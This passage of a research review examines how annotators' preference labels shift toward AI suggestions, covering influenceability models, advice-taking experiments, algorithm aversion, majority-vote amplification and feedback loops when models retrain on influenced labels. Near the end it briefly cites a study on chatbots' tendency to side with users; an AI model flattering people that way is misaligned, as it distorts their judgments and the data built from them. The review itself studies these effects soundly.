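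If people only averaged their own guess with the group's, adding 4 to every guess would add 4 to the revised guess, and λ would be 1. For the second-round guess, the best-fitting values were 0.67 in the colour game and 0.74 in the counting game. When everyone in a group started unusually high, part of the excess disappeared in the second round, probably because players looked at the picture again and corrected themselves.

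An unusually high guess tends to be above the group's mean, so correcting it can look like influence. The study had no control group that guessed again without seeing the others' guesses, so it can't show how much of the 0.32 and 0.34 is drift.

### Why the researchers avoided questions of taste

Preference labelling has almost none of the features the researchers wanted in a task. They wanted opinions that could change gradually, so they used numbers and ruled out multiple-choice questions with unordered options, such as a list of holiday destinations. They also wanted to pay people for accuracy to encourage serious effort, which required a right answer and ruled out subjective questions, such as those about politics or religion.

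These were sensible choices for a first test, but they gave players a good reason to move towards the group. In the colour game, the median error of individual first guesses was 37% larger than that of the group's mean, so moving towards the mean usually made a guess more accurate. In the counting game, the gap was only 8%. More influenceable players also improved more between the first two rounds (the correlation was 0.41 in the colour game and 0.22 in the counting game). Someone choosing between two poems has no comparable reason to think that the average of other people's tastes is closer to the truth.

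The researchers say their method could in principle extend to "any sort of continuous judgment revision". A slider from "A much better" to "B much better" might qualify, but a plain choice between A and B doesn't. The players also saw guesses from five people of equal standing, whereas annotators usually see one answer, from an AI model.

The researchers present their two games as a test of whether the model works more generally. The counting game was harder, yet the distribution of influenceability was almost the same in both games, with no significant difference. This result is useful for applying a common value to a similar task, but it provides little evidence about individuals, because most people played only one game. If half of the players had an influenceability of 0.1 and half had 0.6 in the colour game, and the two halves swapped values in the counting game, the distributions would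 be identical, but each player's value in one game would be the wrong prediction for the other. Thirty-six people played both games and could have provided a direct test, but the researchers don't report how their values compared.

### A later test on the same data

The journal later issued a *Correction* (2020), which only added a dataset missing from the list of supporting files and didn't change any results.

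In *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) used data from the guessing games to compare averaging with a rule in which people move towards the median. They object that averaging gives the most distant opinions the most influence, so one absurdly high guess can raise everyone else's. The median avoids this because it stays the same when the highest guess gets even higher.

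They used 55 players from the colour game and 71 from the counting game who had answered all 30 questions. When a model needed a value specific to each player, they fitted that value on the first 20 questions and tested the model on the last ten. This is closer to real forecasting than a random split, which can use later answers to predict earlier ones. The table shows the median error in predicting the guess players made after first seeing the group's answers.

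| Prediction | Colour game (points) | Counting game (% of the player's actual guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Players adopt the group's mean | 5.0 | 15.1% |
| Players adopt the group's median | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Players move part of the way to the mean | 2.1 | 5.9% |
| Players move part of the way to the median | 2.0 | 5.4% |

The median predicts revisions clearly better than the mean if we assume everyone adopts the group's view completely, but few people do. If we instead assume each player moves part of the way, at their own rate, the two rules are almost equally accurate and their confidence intervals overlap. The choice doesn't matter for ordinary annotation, because the annotator sees only one suggestion, which is both the mean and the median.

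This test provides some support for partial movement on later questions. But Mei and colleagues didn't compare their predictions with those of the null model or a model that uses one value for everyone, so we can't tell from their results whether the personal values were worth estimating.

### Whether influenceability belongs to the person

Mei and colleagues doubt that influenceability is a lasting trait, so a project may not be able to measure it once and use the value for years. Some people had taken part in the guessing games several times, and their values varied widely from session to session. For the final revision, one player moved 69% of the way towards the group's median in one session, 48% in another and 2% in a third. This is one person, perhaps an extreme case, and each value is an estimate with some error, but a prediction for the third session based on either of the other two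 would have been badly wrong.

A more systematic study found the opposite. *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019) introduced a five-minute test, the Berlin Estimate Adjustment Task, in which people estimate the number of animals in an image, see one other person's estimate, and then estimate again. Each person's score is their average adjustment. People were consistent from one image to the next, and their scores were considerably reliable when they retook the test nine months later. The scores also carried over to other social learning tasks and correlated with how conformist people said they were.

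This test measures essentially the same thing as the guessing games. A later version, in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, shows people three estimates and divides their adjustment by the distance to the mean of those estimates, which is the formula for influenceability. The original version is closer to annotation than the guessing games are because people see only one answer.

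The result can be true even though personal values hardly improved the predictions in the guessing games. A test can reliably show that one person tends to adjust more than another without predicting either person's next answer well, because each answer also varies a lot at random. In the invented example above, a player with an influenceability of 0.3 differs from a typical player by one point per game, while her answers vary randomly by five. That difference would be almost invisible in a single game but obvious over hundreds.

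Stability also seems to depend on the task. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested 39 people twice, two weeks apart, on a task in which the quality of the advice kept changing. Most of their measures had an intraclass correlation below 0.5, where 1 means that differences between people stay the same from one session to the next and 0 means that they don't carry over. The sample was small, and the measures described how people learn about an adviser rather than how far they move towards one answer. But annotators also learn about an adviser as they work. Someone who notices two obvious mistakes by a model in the morning may well trust it less that afternoon.

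Even the favourable evidence is not enough for a preference project. *Brain structure correlates of social information use* summarises the earlier findings as showing that people differ consistently "within a given context", and lists uncertainty and task difficulty among the things that change how much they rely on others. A project could use the animal test to rank its annotators by how far they are likely to move. That ranking might also hold for preferences, though none of these studies tested it. The values themselves are less likely to hold. If everyone moved half as far when judging chatbot responses as when counting animals, the ranking would still be correct, but every predicted movement would be twice the actual one.

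## Advice from a model compared with advice from people

The guessing games and the animal-counting test both measured how people respond to other people's estimates, but annotators usually know that a suggestion comes from a machine. If they trust machines more or less than they trust each other, an influenceability value measured with peers will be wrong for annotation, even if the task is the same.

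### The same advice with two labels

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label saying whether it came from people or AI. This separated the effect of the source from the quality of the advice. They recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers in total. In the main experiments, Americans each answered 32 questions of one kind. They identified the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and education.

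Participants answered each two-choice question by marking a position on a slider that ran from "Definitely" one answer to "Definitely" the other. They then saw the advice on the same slider, next to an icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. They never learned whether their answers or the advice had been right.

In both conditions, the advice came from people. It was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. Half of the time, the researchers shifted this average at random to make the advice more varied and less accurate. They told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate.

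The slider makes this experiment closer to preference labelling than the guessing games were. The questions still had right answers, though sarcasm is partly open to interpretation.

The researchers counted an answer as changed, which they call "activation", if it moved by at least 3.5% of the slider's length, the width of the slider's handle.

| Task | Answers changed after "human" advice | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Which source most participants thought would do better |
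|---|---|---|---|
| Art period | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI (66.7%) |
| City | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI (62.0%) |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI (66.0%) |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | People (80.0%) |

The label changed the activation rate by about six percentage points in every task, always in favour of the source that most participants thought was better at that task. The rates don't measure drift, because no group answered twice without advice. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label caused the differences between the columns.

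Following the advice more often usually helped. On the art task, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with "AI" advice and by 7.1 with "human" advice. On the sarcasm task it rose by 3.3 points with either.

People who changed their answers seem to have moved about equally far for both sources. The weight of advice among these answers did not differ significantly in any of the four tasks. The label may still have affected distance, because the people who moved may have differed between the two conditions. If the "AI" label persuaded some hesitant participants to make small changes, those could offset larger changes by everyone else.

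### Deciding whether to move and how far

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain the results with a two-stage model. In the activation stage, people decide whether to use the advice at all. In the integration stage, those who use it decide how far to move. Average influenceability is then:

average influenceability = share of answers that move × average weight of advice among those that move

Suppose the label affects only the share of people who move, and the value measured with human advice is 0.30. The value for AI advice would then be 0.30 × 52.3/46.0, or about 0.34, on the art task and 0.30 × 34.0/39.8, or about 0.26, on the sarcasm task. A developer who used the human value for both tasks would underestimate movement on the art task and overestimate it on the sarcasm task.

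The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to see what predicts activation. Its coefficients are hard to interpret, so the last column of the table shows how each would affect the probability for someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of changing their answer.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice favours the answer the person already chose | −1.555 | 17% |
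| The person's first answer is more confident by one standard deviation | −0.584 | 36% |
| The advice is more confident by one standard deviation | 0.218 | 55% |
| The person's belief that this source is the better one is stronger by one standard deviation | 0.244 | 56% |
| The label is "AI" instead of "human" | 0.162 | 54% |

The effect of the label in the last row could easily be due to chance. Once the regression accounts for what people believe about the source, the label has no clear effect of its own. People's beliefs about whether a machine is good at the task seem to matter instead.

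But that belief may not be much use for predicting individuals. Its coefficient was similar in the UK (0.217) but smaller and not statistically significant among participants from Asia (0.101). The researchers also repeated the art task with new participants, telling them that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate. The coefficient was −0.003 in the 65% group, −0.222 in the 95% group and 0.223 in the original 80% group, and none of these was reliably different from zero.

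The question and the advice had larger effects than the source of the advice. People who were unsure, or whose first answer conflicted with the advice, were much more likely to shift their answers. People who were certain and saw advice that agreed with them had almost no room to shift. This fits the earlier suspicion that suggestions have the most effect on close pairs.

In a second regression, which covers the integration stage, the label (−0.023) and belief in the source (0.001) had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers counted movement towards the person's original answer as positive and movement away from it as negative. If AI advice made people move further in both directions, the effects would partly cancel out and the coefficient could still be close to zero. The comparison of weights of advice doesn't have this problem, so it is the main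 support for the claim that people move equally far.

The same scoring explains the largest coefficient in this regression, 0.661 for advice that agreed with the first answer. Agreeing advice pushes people towards their first answer and opposing advice pushes them away from it, so the coefficient would be positive even if both moved people equally far. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that agreement encourages larger changes.

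### Dermatologists

Professional annotators may respond differently from crowdworkers, so the researchers asked 37 dermatologists to decide from a photo whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from an image-recognition model that was right 83.3% of the time, and the researchers again labeled it as either human or AI.

The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers after "AI" advice, and their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0%. After "human" advice, they changed 29.8%, and their accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.2%. They may not care where advice comes from, but the sample was too small to show this. If a dermatologist had a 50% chance of following human advice, the regression is compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 26% to 79% for the same advice from an AI. The "human" was also an anonymous stranger, whereas doctors normally consult colleagues they know.

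More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers. Each additional standard deviation of experience, about nine years, would reduce a 50% chance of changing an answer to about 30%. Experience had no clear effect on how far they moved.

### What an average of 0.3 can hide

If people first decide whether to use advice, an average influenceability of 0.3 may not match any individual's. In a hypothetical example, three groups of 100 annotators use a slider from 0 (A is definitely better) to 100 (B is definitely better). Everyone starts at 30, which means they prefer A, and then sees a suggestion of 80.

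| Group | Ignore the suggestion (stay at 30) | Compromise | Adopt the suggestion (move to 80) | Average influenceability | Now prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | 0 | 100 (move to 45) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Mixed | 50 | 40 (move to 55) | 10 | 0.3 | 50 |

The average final answer is 45 in all three groups, as the averaging model predicts, but the number of people who switch from A to B is 0, 30 or 50, depending on the group. In the all-or-nothing group, the predicted answer of 45 is off by 15 points for people who ignored the suggestion and by 35 for those who adopted it. An accurate average is therefore not enough to predict preference labels, because each label depends on which side of the midpoint a person's final answer falls.

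Real groups tend to look more like the mixed one. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) cites Soll and Larrick's 2009 observation that the distribution of the weight of advice usually has three peaks, at 0, at 1 and in between. The average weight in advice studies is often 0.2 to 0.3, in large part because many people just keep their first answer. A low average therefore doesn't necessarily show that people trust themselves too much when they combine opinions.

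Himmelstein's dual hurdle model treats the three responses separately. Each person has one score for declining the advice (u) and another for adopting it (v), and the chances of each response are:

P(decline) = e^u / (1 + e^u + e^v)

P(adopt) = e^v / (1 + e^u + e^v)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + e^u + e^v)

The scores u and v can both depend on the person and the situation, such as how far the advice is from the person's first answer. A separate part of the model predicts how far people move when they compromise. For the mixed group, u is about 0.22 and v is about −1.39, which gives a 50% chance of keeping the first answer, a 10% chance of adopting the advice and a 40% chance of compromising. If people move halfway to the advice when they compromise, the average influenceability is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.3.

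Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the pattern varied a lot across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

How well we can predict individuals depends heavily on whether different people ignore and adopt suggestions, or the same people do both on different occasions. If half of the annotators always ignore suggestions and a tenth always adopt them, one number per person works very well for these annotators, because their values are 0 and 1. But if every annotator ignores half of the suggestions and adopts a tenth of them, everyone has the same value of 0.3, and we can't use it to predict what anyone will do next.

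People seem to differ from one another in how they use advice, and the same person seems to vary from one suggestion to the next. Himmelstein and Budescu found substantial evidence that some people tend to choose between the two answers while others tend to average them. The effects of confidence and agreement in Vodrahalli's experiment suggest that the same person will also use some suggestions and ignore others. A project could give each annotator separate probabilities of declining and adopting, but it would need more data to estimate them. For example, among annotators who adopt a tenth of suggestions, about one in five wouldn't adopt any of the first 15 they saw.

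### Nearby advice and experience with the adviser

The distance between the advice and a person's first answer also affects whether they use the advice. Schultze et al. (2015) found that people were much more likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it. People moved further in absolute terms as the distance grew, though perhaps by less for each additional step. In Himmelstein and Budescu's summary of this research, in which participants estimated distances between European capitals, people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first answer or very far from it. A single influenceability value would not capture either pattern.

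When advice was close to people's first answer, it made them more confident in that answer, even when they appeared to ignore the advice. A suggestion might therefore change a preference label from "slightly better" to "much better" without changing which response wins, and a project that recorded only the winner would miss this change.

People also change how they use advice as they get to know the adviser. Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, asked people to judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. In each of 15 rounds with the same human partner, participants saw the partner's answer, could revise their own, and then saw the correct direction. When the partner had a much easier version of the task, participants mostly ignored the partner's answers at first but switched to adopting them within a few rounds.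 When the partner was no better than they were, they almost always ignored the advice.

The researchers' model has people keep a running score of their partner's quality:

new score = old score + own error − 2 × partner's error

People ignore the partner when the score is below 15, compromise when it is between 15 and 55, and adopt the partner's answer when it is above 55. Suppose a person is typically wrong by 30 degrees and their partner by 10. The score rises by 10 each round, so the person starts to compromise after two rounds and adopts the partner's answers after six. If the partner is typically wrong by 20 degrees instead, the score falls by 10 each round, so the person always ignores the partner, even though the partner is more accurate.

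The 2 in the formula fitted the data best, so people seem to have counted their partner's errors about twice as heavily as their own. Annotators who compare responses rarely see a correct answer, so they may treat any suggestion they disagree with as an error. In that case, annotators with unusual tastes would soon stop following the model's suggestions.

### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

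Psychologists disagree about whether people generally prefer advice from people or from machines. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found evidence that people prefer advice from machines. They gave participants identical advice, always an average of earlier participants' answers, and described it as coming either from other people or from an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithm" advice |
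|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a potential date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave the algorithm's advice roughly 50% to 75% more weight than human advice. The weights for human advice were similar to the roughly one third that Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found with peers, so using a peer value for a machine could considerably underestimate the machine's influence. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, the researchers expected on average that people would give more weight to human advice.

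Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In five studies, participants predicted business students' performance or US states' rankings by airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person's forecasts were usually the participant's own, but in one study they were someone else's.

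Before choosing between the model and the person, participants saw the model's results, the person's results, both or neither. Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even though the model was more accurate and 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results had seen it do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves.

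These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those studies who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Logg's own participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was.

Whether people choose an algorithm's estimate also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated part of one of Dietvorst's studies without showing anyone the results. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be people's overconfidence in their own judgment, and an annotator who rejects a model's suggestion might have rejected a colleague's too.

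But seeing mistakes can't be the whole explanation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues report two preregistered studies in which feedback showed participants that an algorithm was good but not perfect. The researchers had expected aversion, but participants still gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, also did not find that people generally use human advice more.

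Choosing an adviser may be different from using advice. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to one forecaster in advance, whereas Darrah's could see the advice and move part of the way towards it. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) found in forecasting experiments that people tended to choose advisers that combined human and algorithmic input, but the type they chose made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, likewise found that people's preferences between human and algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Asking annotators which source they prefer would therefore be a poor way to predict drift.

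Annotation resembles Logg's experiments more than Dietvorst's, because annotators see a suggestion and then decide what to do with it. But like Dietvorst's participants, they may come to notice the model's mistakes.

Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed Logg's data with the dual hurdle model. They found that the algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice completely, but did not affect how far they moved when they compromised. Vodrahalli similarly concluded that the source affects an initial decision, but the two models divide the process differently, and the decision affected is not the same in each. Vodrahalli's integration stage includes people who adopt the advice completely, so a rise in full adoption should have appeared there as larger movements.

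Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals in US national security, who gave little weight to advice from either source. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. This result and the one for experienced dermatologists suggest that specialist annotators may change their labels less than crowdworkers do, but also benefit less from good suggestions.

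### Language models and matters of taste

Much of this research used simple algorithms or just the word "algorithm". In a more recent forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The two values are close, and both are higher than most of the values for peers. But the human adviser was an expert, and an adviser's perceived quality affects how much weight people give the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, found that participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

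The values also depend on the method. The calculation behind the human expert's 0.44 excludes cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, and limits every ratio to between 0 and 1. A pooled estimate from the same experiment gives the expert a weight of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. The choice of method can therefore change one value by 0.11, so a difference of 0.03 between two sources means little.

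Participants who saw two recommendations at once gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. Annotators who see a pre-filled label and also ask a chatbot might likewise change their labels more than they would with either alone.

People may have good reason to trust a machine less on matters of taste than on forecasts. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Their own dating experiment found the opposite, but its participants were predicting someone else's taste. Preference labelling can involve either task, since annotators may predict which response the user would want or choose the one they like better themselves.

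The largest of the reviews supports this distinction. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the decision didn't need to account for an individual's circumstances. When either condition was missing, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor even when an AI is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel their case is unique.

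On this account, annotators should follow a model more readily when they compare two programs than when they compare two condolence messages. The sarcasm results are consistent with this. But the review's averages can't be converted into weights of advice, because they combine attitudes with behaviour and the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes. In another large review, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and often depends on how researchers study it. A value from a few years ago may therefore be out of date.

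In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but final donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Like a preference, a donation decision has no correct answer. Some participants may still have changed their minds, even though the results for whole groups were similar. Only 64% of those who talked to a person believed that they had, which could have weakened the comparison, but the donation result was the same among those who believed it.

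### Whether the same people follow both sources

A developer who tests annotators with advice from peers needs to know whether the people most influenced by peers are also the most influenced by a model. Identical averages for the two sources wouldn't establish this, because individuals could still differ. Someone who distrusts strangers but relies on a chatbot every day might score 0.1 with peers and 0.6 with a model. Vodrahalli's and Logg's experiments can't show whether the same people are easily influenced by both, because each participant received advice from only one source.

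Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable views of AI missed more of its errors, which suggests that part of a person's response to advice is specific to machines. A test using advice from peers would miss that part. It would be safer to measure how much annotators are influenced by suggestions from the model they will see, on the kind of pairs they will label.

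## One fixed source shown to every annotator

Influenceability describes how far one person moves. A labelling project shows the same suggestion to many people and combines their labels, so the way their individual shifts add up also matters.

In a group of peers, many of the shifts cancel because people with high estimates move down towards the group's mean and people with low estimates move up. If everyone is equally influenceable, the mean doesn't change. An AI model that suggests labels is a fixed source, meaning that it doesn't revise its answer in response to the people it influences. It moves everyone towards that answer.

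### A shift that more annotators can't remove

An annotator's private view is the answer they would give alone. If x̄ is the average private view, m is the model's answer and everyone has influenceability a, then:

average label = x̄ + a × (m − x̄)

The number of annotators doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose private views average 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the model's answer is 60. With an influenceability of 0.3, the average label will be about 46 whether the project hires 10 people or 1,000. Hiring 1,000 instead of 10 only reduces the standard error of that average from about 4.4 points to 0.4.

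On this scale, annotators who start above 60 move down, which partly offsets the upward moves of those who start below 60. This doesn't happen when annotators choose between A and B. Nobody can be more than 100% likely to choose A, so everyone who follows a suggestion of A moves toward A.

Theorists call someone who never changes their mind a stubborn agent. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes an early model by Taylor in which the stubborn agents are mass media that broadcast unchanging opinions. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, show that everyone in a connected group eventually reaches a lone stubborn agent's opinion, unless other people also hold on to their first opinions. But this takes many rounds of exchange, and annotators usually see each suggestion once.

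*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) compares a news source whose opinion never changes with one that revises its opinion like everybody else. Suppose 1,000 people each have the same number of contacts, their opinions average 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the source is at 0.60. If people give a fixed source as much weight as their own first opinion, the average ends at 0.55. If the source revises its opinion, the average can't rise above 0.5006, because the source is then only one opinion among 1,001.

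A shared shift can still improve the labels if the model is accurate enough. Tian and colleagues judge social influence by whether it reduces the expected squared error of the group's average, assuming that people start with independent, unbiased estimates. Adding an independent, unbiased fixed source to their calculation gives a simple condition. If V is the expected squared error of the unaided average and S is that of the source, the suggestion helps only when:

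a < 2V / (V + S)

Suppose a typical annotator is wrong by 20 points and the model by 10. With five annotators, V is 80 and the suggestion helps if influenceability is below 0.89. With 100 annotators, V is 4 and the threshold falls to 0.08. The same suggestion can therefore make a small panel's answer more accurate but a large panel's less accurate.

Almaatouq and colleagues found that a single dominant influence tends to help when a few enormous guesses would otherwise distort the average. That benefit is unlikely to extend to preferences, because a five-point scale limits how extreme any answer can be.

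### How majority voting enlarges the shift

Suppose each annotator accepts a label with probability 0.45 alone and 0.70 after seeing a model suggest it. If we apply the averaging formula to these probabilities, influenceability is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45. The chance that at least three of five annotators accept the label is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This gives 41% without the suggestion and 84% with it, so a shift of 25 percentage points in each person becomes a shift of 43 points in the majority. Larger panels enlarge it further:

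| Number of annotators | Majority accepts without the suggestion | Majority accepts with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% |
| 25 | 31% | 98% |

According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting improves accuracy when each person is right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. A wrong suggestion can break the first condition. If the label in this example is wrong, a majority of 25 people rejects it 69% of the time without the suggestion and 2% with it.

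The calculation assumes that the probability of accepting a label is the same for every annotator and every label, and that annotators decide independently once they have seen the suggestion. At the opposite extreme, all annotators might accept the same 45% of labels and reject the rest. If the suggestions raised that share to 70%, the share accepted by majority vote would rise by 25 points, the same as each annotator's acceptance rate.

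Real labels fall in between. The crowd's shift in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* was about as large as the one calculated here for five people, but all five annotators accepted the same label far more often than the formula predicts (8% against a predicted 2% without suggestions, and at least 28% against a predicted 17% with them). Some labels were evidently much easier to accept than others.

### Why agreement rises even when the suggestion is wrong

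If two annotators with private views x₁ and x₂ have the same influenceability, the difference between their labels after they see the suggestion is:

(1 − a) × (x₁ − x₂)

The model's answer cancels out when one annotator's label is subtracted from another's. If every annotator has an influenceability of 0.3, every disagreement shrinks by 30%, whether the model is right, wrong or answering at random. Better agreement after a project introduces suggestions therefore doesn't show whether the suggestions are good.

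When a share p of annotators choose A over B, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the voting example, agreement rises from 50.5% to 58%. Agreement can also fall if the suggestion contradicts a clear majority without overturning it. For example, if 20% of people choose A without a suggestion and 45% choose it after seeing "A", agreement drops from 68% to 50.5%.

Showing different annotators the answers of different models would do less to prevent a shared shift if the models make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good sources reduces the typical error by 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

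The figure probably overstates how much bias the models share, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they share no bias. The result for forecasts may also not hold for preferences, although the AI judges in the earlier comparison agreed with each other more than with people.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices converge, apparently in part because it gave them useful information. Chatbots' tendency to side with the user should instead push choices apart, because annotators who question a chatbot themselves may each get a different answer.

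### Retraining the model on the labels

The source is fixed only during a round of labelling. A developer may then retrain the model on the labels and show annotators its new answers in the next round.

Suppose first that annotators' private views stay at h. Seeing the model's answer m, they give labels that average h + a(m − h). Retraining then moves the model a fraction b of the way to those labels:

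new m = m + b × [h + a(m − h) − m]

Subtracting h from both sides gives the new gap between the model and the annotators:

new m − h = [1 − b(1 − a)] × (m − h)

If b is 0.5 and no annotator follows the suggestions, the gap between the model and the annotators' own view halves each round. With an influenceability of 0.3, 65% of the gap remains after each round, and with 0.6, 80% remains, because the labels already lean towards the model and so correct it less. The model still reaches the annotators' view eventually, unless the annotators copy it completely.

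The outcome is different if private views move too, for example because annotators absorb the model's standards and apply them to later pairs. Suppose people and model each move towards the view the other held at the start of the round:

new h = h + a(m − h)

new m = m + b(h − m)

If we multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them, the two movements cancel. The quantity bh + am therefore stays the same in every round. The gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b each time, so it shrinks to nothing and both sides reach a common view:

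common view = (b × people's starting view + a × model's starting view) / (a + b)

If people give the model a weight of 0.3 and the model gives people a weight of 0.5, the view they converge on is 62.5% the people's starting view and 37.5% the model's.

The order of events changes the model's share. In ordinary annotation, people see the suggestion first, and the model then trains on their labels. Each round multiplies the gap between them by (1 − a)(1 − b), and summing the people's movements over all rounds gives the model a share of a / (a + b − ab). With the same weights, the share is 46% instead of 37.5%. The table follows people who start at 40 and a model that starts at 80.

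| Round | Model, if private views stay at 40 | People and model, if both move at once | People and model, if people move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 40 and 80 | 40 and 80 |
| 1 | 66 | 52 and 60 | 52 and 66 |
| 2 | 56.9 | 54.4 and 56 | 56.2 and 61.1 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 54.9 and 55.2 | 57.7 and 59.4 |
| Limit | 40 | 55 and 55 | 58.5 and 58.5 |

In all three cases, the model and its annotators end in perfect agreement. A developer who tracked only that agreement couldn't tell whether the model had learned the annotators' views or the annotators had adopted the model's.

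If the developer never retrains the model, b is 0 and everyone ends at the model's view, as with a stubborn agent. Faster retraining gives people's starting view more weight. But in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that fast retraining is risky. They use similar equations for people who also influence one another, but their AI starts with no view of its own and takes its first answer from the population, so it can only change whose views count most. When it retrains quickly, it repeats opinions that a dominant group has already spread, and no meaningful range of training weights improves the outcome across all the networks they consider. A model that suggests preference labels usually has a view from earlier training, so a project could face both this problem and the pull toward the model's own view.

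The long-run result changes if some training labels come from people who never see suggestions. If these people keep the original view and supply a fixed share of the labels, everyone must end at that view, however small the share. This is because the exposed annotators stop moving only when they agree with the model, and the model then stops only when it agrees with the unexposed people, who now act as the stubborn agents. The return can be very slow, however. With the weights used above and people moving first, halving the remaining distance eventually takes about 29 rounds if a tenth of the labels come from unexposed people, and about five rounds if half do.

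Averaging may understate the effect of training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a model that learns to produce more of the outputs users choose, while users' tastes drift towards what it produces. Each round of selection multiplies the advantage of popular outputs. Without outside data, one output with a large enough head start can crowd out all the others. If a large enough share of the data is fixed reference data, the outcome does not depend on the starting point.

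### What experiments on people have found

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers. Then 50 new participants judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own.

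Participants switched answers on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed, compared with 4.0% of trials in a separate experiment where they saw no one else's answers, a difference of roughly 29 percentage points. When another person's answers replaced the AI's, participants switched on 11.3% of disagreements. Much of the gap between the AI and the person came from the label. Participants switched 31.8% of the time when the researchers labeled human answers as an AI's, and 16.8% when they labeled the AI's answers as a person's. These effects are much larger than the six points that Vodrahalli and colleagues found.

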